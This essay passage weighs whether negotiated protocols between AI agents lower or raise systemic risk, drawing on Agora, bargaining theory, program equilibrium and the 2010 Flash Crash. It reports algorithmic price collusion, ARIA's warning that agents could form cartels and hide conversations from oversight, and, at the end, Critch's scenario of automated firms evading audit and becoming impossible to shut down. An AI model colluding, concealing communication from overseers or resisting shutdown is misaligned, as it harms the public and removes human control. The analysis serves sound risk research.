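# Large numbers of interacting autonomous systems: do negotiated protocols reduce or amplify systemic risk?

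## Interacting autonomous systems, negotiated protocols and systemic risk

An autonomous system is a machine or program that plans, acts and reacts to results without a person approving each step. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, trading programs, some weapons, and AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) picks the next action and carries it out through other software. Here, *agent* means any of these systems, and an agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use both words in roughly this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by 44 researchers, and add that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear.

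An agent can pass every test on its own and still cause harm when it interacts with other agents. Driving on the left, for example, is safe where everyone does it but dangerous where everyone else drives on the right. When agents react to one another, the group's behaviour depends on the links between them as well as on the quality of each agent. But developers test AI systems mostly in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

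### Where agents of different owners meet

Until recently, most groups of AI agents worked in closely controlled settings. The operator of an automated warehouse, for example, sets the rules for how its robots move and can halt them all. In an *open environment*, by contrast, agents with many different owners interact, and no one has authority over all of them.

The best figures for 2026 come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and edit it together. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), records new highs in activity as developers build with agents. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed edits that a project's managers may accept or refuse) in March and of more than 40% in September. Agents drafted 110 million requests in September, about six times as many as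 in March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that the site now handles 7.4 billion commits (saved changes) a month, six times the level of a year earlier, and that the extra code required another 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage.

These counts measure how often agents propose changes, many of which may never overlap with another agent's work. But an agent editing code that another agent changed that morning has to work with those changes, even if the two never exchange a message.

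Autonomous systems interact more directly in shops and markets. In 2017, petrol stations in Germany began to widely adopt adaptive pricing software, which sets prices partly from data about competitors. In finance, Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents, though still fairly rare, already traded assets worth millions of dollars. Designers are also preparing for agents that pay each other. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 communication protocols for agents, describes one called ACP-AgentUnion, under which an agent can demand credentials or payment before it performs a service, and can deduct credits as the customer uses it. These features do not show how much business agents do in this way.

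### Three meanings of "negotiated protocol"

A protocol is a set of rules that two or more systems follow when they exchange messages or share a resource. In a *negotiated* protocol, the parties agree on the form or the terms among themselves instead of accepting those set by an owner. The term covers three different activities, and evidence about one does not easily apply to the others.

People usually negotiate the protocol, agreeing on a standard before any agent runs. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, connects a language model to outside tools and data. A program called a server publishes a list of its functions and the inputs each one needs, and the agent reads the list and calls a function in the prescribed format. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent posts an Agent Card, a small file with its name, abilities, address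 and login requirements. When one agent gives another a job, the job moves through fixed states such as working, completed or failed, so both agents can track its progress.

Agents can also agree on a message format while they are running, without an engineer specifying it in advance. They negotiate which fields a request will contain and which units the answer will use, and then keep to what they agreed.

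Agents may also have to negotiate the terms of a deal, such as which of two cars yields at a narrow bridge or who pays for a late shipment. Here one side's gain may be the other's loss, which is seldom true of a message format. Two agents that use the same format for prices can still fail to agree on a price. People who hope machines will settle disputes that now end in conflict are mostly hoping for agreement on terms, but the protocols engineers have built so far deal mainly with connections and formats.

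### Agora: agents that write their own message formats

The best-documented example of agents agreeing on message formats while running is Agora, a system from researchers at the University of Oxford and the company Eigent AI. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) argue that no single format does well at being *versatile* (able to carry many kinds of message), *efficient* (inexpensive to run) and *portable* (needing little human work to support) all at once. They call this the agent communication trilemma. A fixed format for banking data is easy to adopt but can carry only banking messages. Ordinary English can carry any message and needs no special programming, but it is expensive because a language model has to read and write every message. It is also ambiguous, so one agent may ask for a temperature in Fahrenheit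 when the other has a tool that answers in Celsius.

Agora avoids the trilemma by using different formats for different traffic. Marro and colleagues illustrate this with two agents. Alice, which runs on Meta's Llama 3, manages bookings for a guided-tour service in London. Bob is a weather service that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

At first, Alice asks in plain English for the forecast for a date. Bob looks it up in a database and replies in English that the day will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees and 12 millimetres of rain. Both agents pay for a call to a language model each time they do this, and after enough exchanges those calls make up most of the cost. Alice therefore checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol, finds none, and starts negotiating one. After a few rounds, they agree that Alice will send a location and a date, and that Bob will return the temperature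 in Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the weather.

The written result is a *protocol document*, a plain-text description containing everything another agent would need to follow the protocol. Its name is its *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text and that changes if anyone alters the text. Any agent can calculate the hash for itself, so no central office has to register or name protocols.

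Each agent then writes a routine, a piece of ordinary code, to handle its side of the exchange. From then on, Alice's messages carry the hash, the data and a list of places to download the document. An agent that has never seen the protocol can fetch the text, confirm that the hash matches and store it for later. If a routine fails, or a request is too unusual to justify a protocol, the agents go back to English. In the weather example, the negotiation and the code cost 4.3 US cents, against 2 cents for an average exchange in English, so the protocol pays for itself by the third use.

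Marro and colleagues then ran a network of 100 agents, made up of 85 assistants with errands to run and 15 servers offering services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food. The agents used three different language models and two kinds of database, and they could share protocol documents through three common stores. Model calls for 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only natural language, nearly five times as much. As documents spread, agents converged on the same protocols for the same tasks without any authority choosing them. Chains of services also formed. To deliver a meal, an assistant contacted a restaurant, the restaurant contacted a delivery service, and the delivery service queried a traffic agent about the roads. Each agent had information only about its immediate neighbours in the chain.

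This 2024 result is about cost and reflects the models and prices of that year. The researchers told the agents which address belonged to which service and set up the links between them by hand. The agents had errands to complete and no competing interests, so the test supports the claim that agents can agree on *how* to talk. It was not designed to show whether they can agree when agreement would leave one of them worse off.

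*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols selected in July 2025. Only two of them, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), let agents negotiate a format while running. Five others, including MCP and A2A, allow several formats that people define beforehand, and the remaining two prescribe a single format. The taxonomy describes Agora as not ready for production use. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), ANP's designers set out a procedure in which two agents exchange proposals, generate code and test it together before beginning work. They concede that doing this for every conversation would be slow and enormously expensive, so they propose saving the results for reuse, as Agora does.

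Yuan and colleagues found a different gap when they assessed whether each protocol can deliver messages, give them a common structure, and help the two sides check that they mean the same thing. Support for delivery and structure was generally good, but support for checking meaning was sparse. Under most of these protocols, an agent told to book a flight to Springfield can parse the instruction, but nothing in the protocol prompts it to ask which Springfield. A2A and Agora are among the few with an explicit place for such questions. These ratings rest mainly on published specifications, so a careful developer may well have added the missing checks in a particular product. Sander and colleagues also found that privacy safeguards and mechanisms to enforce policies were largely absent across their sample, which bears directly on risk.

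### The vocabulary of systemic risk

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system stops working, not just one part of it. In a power grid, this means a regional blackout rather than a broken line that darkens one street. The line most likely to bring down a grid is not always the largest or the most heavily loaded.

*Correlated failure* occurs when many systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. For example, a flaw in a popular language model can expose every agent that runs on it to the same attack. A *monoculture* is a population of agents that rely on the same or very similar models, data or settings. Hammond and colleagues think AI agents are likely to form monocultures, because few organisations can afford to build leading models and those that do train them on overlapping data.

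Agents can fail together in this way without any contact, but other failures require a link between them. *Coupling* describes how directly and quickly a change in one system forces a change in another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other, and both ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. A *cascade* is a failure that passes from one system to the next through such links. If the traffic agent in Agora's food network reported a closed road as open, the delivery service would accept the job, the restaurant would cook, and the customer would pay for a meal that never came.

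*Governability* is the degree to which someone can observe a system, correct it and stop it in time. A warehouse operator can cut the power to its robots, but nobody can recall a faulty protocol document once agents belonging to a hundred owners have stored copies.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

These terms describe how failures spread. Hammond and colleagues also sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between the agents would be desirable.

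*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different conventions for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. They had the same goal but no shared rule for achieving it, which is the kind of failure a protocol is best suited to fix.

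*Conflict* here means any outcome, among agents whose goals differ but overlap, in which at least one agent could have done better without leaving another worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishing ground. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which language models manage a common lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

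*Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen, typically because it harms a third party. German petrol stations are the standard example. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 9% in places with more than one station and by 28% where exactly two competed. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their strategies in ways that kept prices high. Collusion is awkward for anyone who hopes that machines will bargain well, because it is successful bargaining when judged by the agents' own objectives.

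Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce miscoordination, since more capable agents communicate and predict each other better. They do not extend that optimism to conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse. Some failures fit none of these three categories because they result from incompetence or weak security, whatever the agents' goals. The survey focuses on dangers and deliberately omits nearly all the benefits of agents working together. Much of it also concerns future risks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, acknowledges that most of the dynamics in question had not yet appeared.

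### The dispute

People who expect negotiation between machines to lower risk argue that many damaging conflicts happen because the parties miss an available deal, and that agents able to exchange offers, check facts and commit themselves within seconds will find more of those deals than people do. Their opponents argue that each agreement adds a link to the network, that agents sharing models and protocols will make the same mistakes together, and that the speed that helps two parties settle also leaves no time for anyone to intervene, as in the 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market. A third group thinks the effect of negotiation depends on the rules about who may take part, who is liable for damage and who can stop the agents. The groups disagree partly about facts, such as how alike agents are and whether links between them absorb shocks or pass them on. They also disagree about what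 to count, since a network that settles a thousand small disputes a day could still fail as a whole once a decade.

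## The case that negotiation between machines lowers the risk of conflict

The hope that machines will find deals that people miss draws on two theories that are decades older than AI agents. A theory of war explains why a deal usually exists, and a theory of markets explains why the parties often fail to reach it.

### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states would ever fight if their leaders weigh harms and benefits. He argued that each side's expectation of gain is not enough to explain war. Both sides know beforehand that war will do them some harm, so both should prefer to agree on the likely result without fighting.

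Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, fighting gives A 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and B 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B should accept any that leaves it more than 30, so A must get less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, and Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*.

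In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is 20 in the example. A higher chance of winning for A moves the range but does not close it. If that chance rose to 0.8, A would get between 70 and 90, and B would do badly but still better than by fighting. The settlement need not be fair, since B may be giving way to a threat.

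The result needs three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for all the territory to a guaranteed half (Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception). And the prize must be divisible, which a throne, for example, is not. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. When states fail to divide a prize, he suspects domestic politics is more to blame than the prize itself. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and presumably no one considered having the candidates alternate as king.

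The same arithmetic applies in court, and Fearon notes that his analysis parallels economists' work on pretrial bargaining. If a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning 100 and each side would spend 10 on lawyers, the plaintiff should accept any settlement above 50 and the defendant should pay anything below 70.

Fearon claims that sides that go to war could have made a deal that benefited both. He attributes their failure to do so mainly to private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent, and to *commitment problems*, in which a deal fails because nobody can hold one side to its promise later. People who are hopeful about negotiation between machines accept that such a deal exists, but their explanation of why the parties miss it comes mostly from economics.

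### What it costs to make a deal

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, studied harm between neighbours. In one example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so a rancher who adds the steer gives up that $3. Either way, he adds it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs, so the law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

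This became known as the Coase theorem. In the modern version given by Medema (2020), if everyone is rational and making deals costs nothing, people will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. A stronger claim, that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights, needs further conditions, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer for the things they value.

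Coase himself called the assumption that deals cost nothing to make "very unrealistic". People have to find someone to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and these steps often cost enough to prevent the deal. In his later book *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988), Coase adopted another economist's summary of these *transaction costs* as the costs of search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

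Transaction costs explain how A and B could both be sensible and still pass up a good settlement. Together they gain 20 by not fighting, but if finding, negotiating and policing an agreement costs them 25, they are better off without one. If software cuts that cost to 2, they should settle.

### What machines add at each step

The fullest statement of this hope is Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), is more guarded.

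First, machines could make it easier to find the other parties to a negotiation. Krier imagines a factory that proposes to increase its emissions. Its 10,000 neighbours would struggle to organise by themselves, but their agents could form a coalition and name a joint price almost at once.

Agents could also exchange far more offers than people do. Standard theories of bargaining assume that people are impatient because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and continue them for longer. For example, it might begin negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

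The terms could then include much more detail than a person would bother to write down. Krier's examples include a neighbour who will tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and a commuter who will share a car if it adds less than ten minutes to the journey. A city council has to write one rule for everyone, and that rule will suit few people exactly.

Checking the other side's claims is harder, because people often have good reasons to keep the evidence private. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. With such tools, a patient could let a researcher confirm one fact about a health record without handing over the record. This example comes from *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder.

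Making licences cheaper to negotiate could keep some copyright disputes out of court. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, while dozens of other rights holders were suing. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million, was large enough to justify the legal fees of negotiating it, but a licence for one illustrator's drawings is not. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for such creators. They also expect these agents to miscoordinate, clash and collude, so they want legal and technical supervision built in from the start.

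Making bargaining easier creates its own problem, because everyone can do more of it. When AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers receive a flood of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. It arises partly because effort used to show interest, since an applicant who spent an evening on a cover letter probably wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to deliberately discourage excess applications, for example by charging for each post. Sellers may also respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. They consider it an open empirical question whether people end up better off overall. Congestion could also affect disputes. If a demand for compensation costs pennies to send, agents may send many that no person would have thought worth making.

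### Krier's street and its limits

Krier's most detailed example involves a delivery truck and a child with asthma. The family's agent accounts for the asthma by posting a high price for diesel vehicles to enter the street. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and either pays the residents or drives around. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero or pay to clear the road. A ban on trucks would treat all these journeys alike.

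A single resident could hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and the software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Someone who overstates their price risks losing the deal for everyone, including themselves.

Krier also concedes that someone still has to decide whether people begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, which he regards as a constitutional choice for democratic politics. He accepts that wealth matters too. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, and in that case Medema's condition about wealth fails. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford them, and equal votes instead of payments on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

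Krier's last concessions bear more closely on violence. If the trucking company refuses to pay the fee its agent agreed to, a court has to make it pay, so the whole scheme depends on a working state. But nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself, so a government that promises not to abuse its power can later break that promise, which economists call the political Coase theorem problem. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would deter governments from breaking such promises, but he admits that the problem is tricky. He also accepts that bargaining is useless against someone who wants to release a pathogen. If technology produced a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple way for one person to threaten civilisation, the state would have to forbid its use outright.

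### Promises that the other side can read

Most of Krier's scheme relies on courts to enforce promises. Game theory offers a way for programs to enforce some promises themselves, at least in principle.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes two programmers who each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Both gain if both share, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. With illustrative numbers, one programmer's payoffs look like this:

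| | The other shares | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 3 | 0 |
| **You refuse** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person scores higher by refusing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both refuse and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. If they met repeatedly, each could punish a refusal the next time, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

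In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each programmer submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose a program shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. When both programmers submit this program, the texts match, both programs share, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program refuses, so the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither programmer can lose by trusting the other, because the program shares only after it has checked the other's text. Since neither can gain by switching either, game theorists call this pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

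The result extends to any number of players and to far more complicated games. Each player can secure some minimum payoff whatever the others do. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least that minimum. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish it at once.

However, the theorem does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium. When the sides want different deals, each has a reason to be the first to submit a program that insists on the larger share. Theorists call this a commitment race.

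The rule is also brittle, since one extra space in the text would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore designed a program that simulates its opponent instead of comparing texts. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so his cooperates without simulating in a small random fraction of cases, which ends the chain of simulations. Later work, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, found simulating programs that support a much wider range of outcomes. It also proved that they cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

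Each side must also know that the code it reads is the code the other side will run. Tennenholtz can assume this because one computer receives both programs. Two companies that use their own machines cannot assume it, and two hostile governments are even less able to.

### ARIA's attempt to build it

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme aims to fill this gap. It has nearly £50 million for open-source tools, basic research and competitions, all meant to let agents make contracts with strangers without relying on an intermediary company or platform. ARIA's plan lists abilities that agents might have and people lack. An agent could let another read its code, or commit to a future action in a way others can verify, for instance by erasing part of its memory. A borrower could then show a lender her financial history and have proof afterwards that the lender's agent had deleted it.

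Two kinds of technology would support such promises. Cryptography can prove that a computer ran a particular program correctly, but is still impractical for many uses. Secure hardware uses a special chip to give similar but weaker guarantees, and is practical today. ARIA also funded an exploratory project by Marro, in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, on whether language-model agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and follow contracts. The agents in Agora, which Marro also worked on, had no competing interests, so the new project is a step towards the harder case.

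The main test will be the Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for breaking these organisations. ARIA expects the Arena to open in early 2027, so the programme shows that a public funder takes the idea seriously, but there are no results yet to show whether it works. ARIA also acknowledges in its plan that agents that know cryptography might use it to form cartels against people, and its list of new abilities includes hiding the true nature of a conversation from oversight.

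### From everyday disputes to war

Of the writers cited here, only Fearon writes mainly about violent conflict, and he writes about states and their leaders, not machines. Coase wrote about neighbours and railways. Shahidi and colleagues write about markets, as do Jurcys and Fenwick. Tennenholtz's example is disk space, and ARIA's plan contains no claim about war. Krier deals almost entirely with everyday disputes. He expects people to trust agents first with the office thermostat and parking, then with town planning, and he briefly adds that the same approach might one day help with disputes between states.

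Settling a war, like settling a lawsuit, spares both sides the losses of a fight, and a war wastes far more. Each negotiating tool also has a plausible use between states. Very detailed terms could divide a prize that looks indivisible, although they would do little about the domestic politics that Fearon blames for the indivisibility. A state might prove something about its strength without revealing its plans, which would ease the problem of private information. Commitments that the other side can inspect are meant to address the problem of broken promises.

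The low cost of machine negotiation, on the other hand, matters much less for preventing war. ARIA's plan notes that nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, and in disputes that small, the cost of bargaining decides whether a deal happens. But a peace conference costs very little compared with a war, and when two governments could save thousands of lives by agreeing, the expense of talks is not usually why they fail. Faster contact might help them during a crisis, though it might also rush them into one.

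Krier's street also depends on a government to define rights, enforce contracts and keep the peace, whereas Fearon starts from the premise that no authority can police agreements between states. Easier bargaining could by itself reduce conflict over deliveries, licences and lawsuits, because courts already enforce those deals. Between states, it would have to come with promises that hold without a court. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select, so if a program committed a state to withdraw its troops, generals would still have to give the order.

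## The case that coordination between machines spreads fast, shared failures

Critics of negotiated protocols focus on the network that millions of agreements create, while supporters focus on individual agreements, such as a truck paying to use a street. Across the network, the features that make deals easy can also help failures spread. A common message format lets unfamiliar agents trade, but it also lets a false report pass from agent to agent without translation. Tennenholtz's simplest programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which gives everyone a reason to run the same code and therefore share its flaws.

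Opponents claim that failures among linked machines happen too fast for people to follow, that many machines fail together, and that nobody can stop the failure once it starts. These three claims need different evidence. A payment system that crashes in a second and restarts a minute later has failed fast but done little damage. A flaw in a popular model might affect thousands of firms over several months, which leaves time to fix it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the first failure, its spread and the breakdown of safeguards each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole sequence.

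### Accidents that no single part causes

Much of the theory behind this view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he sorts hazardous systems by two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily understand. The other is *coupling*, which is how quickly and directly a failure in one part affects others. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, so anyone can see what will happen when the first one falls. A large office is complex but loosely coupled, so a misunderstanding may take weeks to do any harm, and someone will probably notice it. Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

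At Three Mile Island, a pump shut down, a valve stuck and a control-room indicator misled the operators. Each fault was ordinary, but together they led to a partial meltdown. Investigators of such accidents often blame the operators. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow regards "human error" as a convenient label for accidents that nobody can otherwise explain, and its use may be a sign that a normal accident has occurred.

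Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding an alarm or a backup. But each new device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest in a way nobody foresaw. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island belonged to an automatic safety system, and tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Perrow concludes that the usual precautions may create new kinds of accident.

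The theory does not give a rate, so a regulator cannot use it to predict whether accidents will happen every year or every century. Agents that react to each other in milliseconds, and whose owners share no plan, seem to fit Perrow's description, but a protocol that made them wait before acting would loosen the coupling.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of a fast failure among automated systems is the US stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. The two sources are not independent, because the report drew on early analysis by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

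The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010). *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC adviser (Berman, 2010), describes how traders' outstanding buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

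At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration.

This rule created a feedback loop. Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast-trading firms buy these contracts and quickly resell them to each other, the volume might double to 40,000, and the program would then sell 3,600. It would respond to the resale of its own contracts as if the market could absorb more.

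Other traders bought E-mini contracts while simultaneously selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:40, the waiting buy orders covered only 15,000 E-mini contracts. Over the next few minutes, those orders almost disappeared and the E-mini fell about 5%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

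At 2:45:28, with buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. The exchange pauses trading when a chain of these orders would push the price outside a set range, which was 6 index points in either direction for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

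Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover. The sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, while the price was rising.

Many individual shares hit their most extreme prices after the pause. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. By 3:08, the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier levels.

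### Why traders withdrew together

SEC staff spent the summer asking trading firms what they had done that afternoon. Berman reports that many stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and they had reached their own limits on risk or losses. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data. At one point Procter & Gamble shares were down 23%, and about $25 million would have bought everything on sale in the next minute. Too few buyers came forward, and the shares were down 36% before they rebounded.

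Each firm's decision was sensible by itself, but the firms' automatic and human safety checks took effect at different moments. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Precautions that protected individual firms left the market without buyers, which is close to what Perrow describes.

The crash is strong evidence that linked machines can fail faster than people can understand. It also shows that a failure can spread between markets, though the firms withdrew for similar reasons and did not all run the same software. One rule could halt all E-mini trading because it happened on a single exchange, so the crash is not evidence that such failures are unstoppable. Shares traded on many exchanges with different rules, and the disorder there lasted longer. The SEC soon approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share on all exchanges if its price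 moved 10% within five minutes. Berman says the rule paused trading in about a dozen stocks in its first few months.

None of these programs negotiated a protocol. They affected one another through prices and volumes, so the crash provides evidence about coupling but very little about agreements between agents. Supporters of machine bargaining could even find some support in it. The firms withdrew partly because they did not know what was happening, and an agent that could prove to buyers who was selling, how much and why might have persuaded some of them to stay.

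### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago exchange objected to the official explanation almost at once, arguing that the sale was too small, or too ordinary, to cause such an extreme event. In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, or placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices would fall. They alleged that this had contributed to the crash.

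Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested both explanations against every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, where they found that imbalances had little or no relation to later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some trading program was monitoring the market for such orders. The official explanation, a very large sale in an already unsettled market, fits their data. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions. Prices followed much the same path that afternoon but without the sudden plunge, so heavy automated traffic is not enough to cause a crash.

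High-frequency traders played a smaller part than many people assumed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they did not change how they traded E-minis as prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. Berman says that high-frequency traders neither started the wave of selling nor steadied the market, but "did ride that wave down".

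Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally keep prices aligned. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. If they are right, too little connection between markets contributed to the crash.

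The five-second pause may not have ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to arrive late at about the time the fall started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so either or both might have reassured traders. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews count against it, since most of the firms that supply buy and sell offers used faster private data.

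The risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the philosopher of science James Weatherall think the search for a culprit is a mistake. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, they compare the market to a pile of sand on which one more grain usually does nothing but occasionally starts an avalanche. They think the state of the pile matters most, and they use Perrow's two properties to explain how markets become so unstable. This would explain why an ordinary sale could have such an extraordinary result, but it is hard to test because almost any trigger would be consistent with it.

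### A process that continues whoever carries it out

The Flash Crash ended in less than an hour, and most prices recovered. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI safety researcher Critch (2021), describes a failure that humanity does not survive. In its several stories, no single person or machine is to blame.

In the main scenario, companies adopt software that automates management. Firms that refuse fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Across mining, construction, power and manufacturing, they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without records to audit. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court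 that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the web too much to shut it down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

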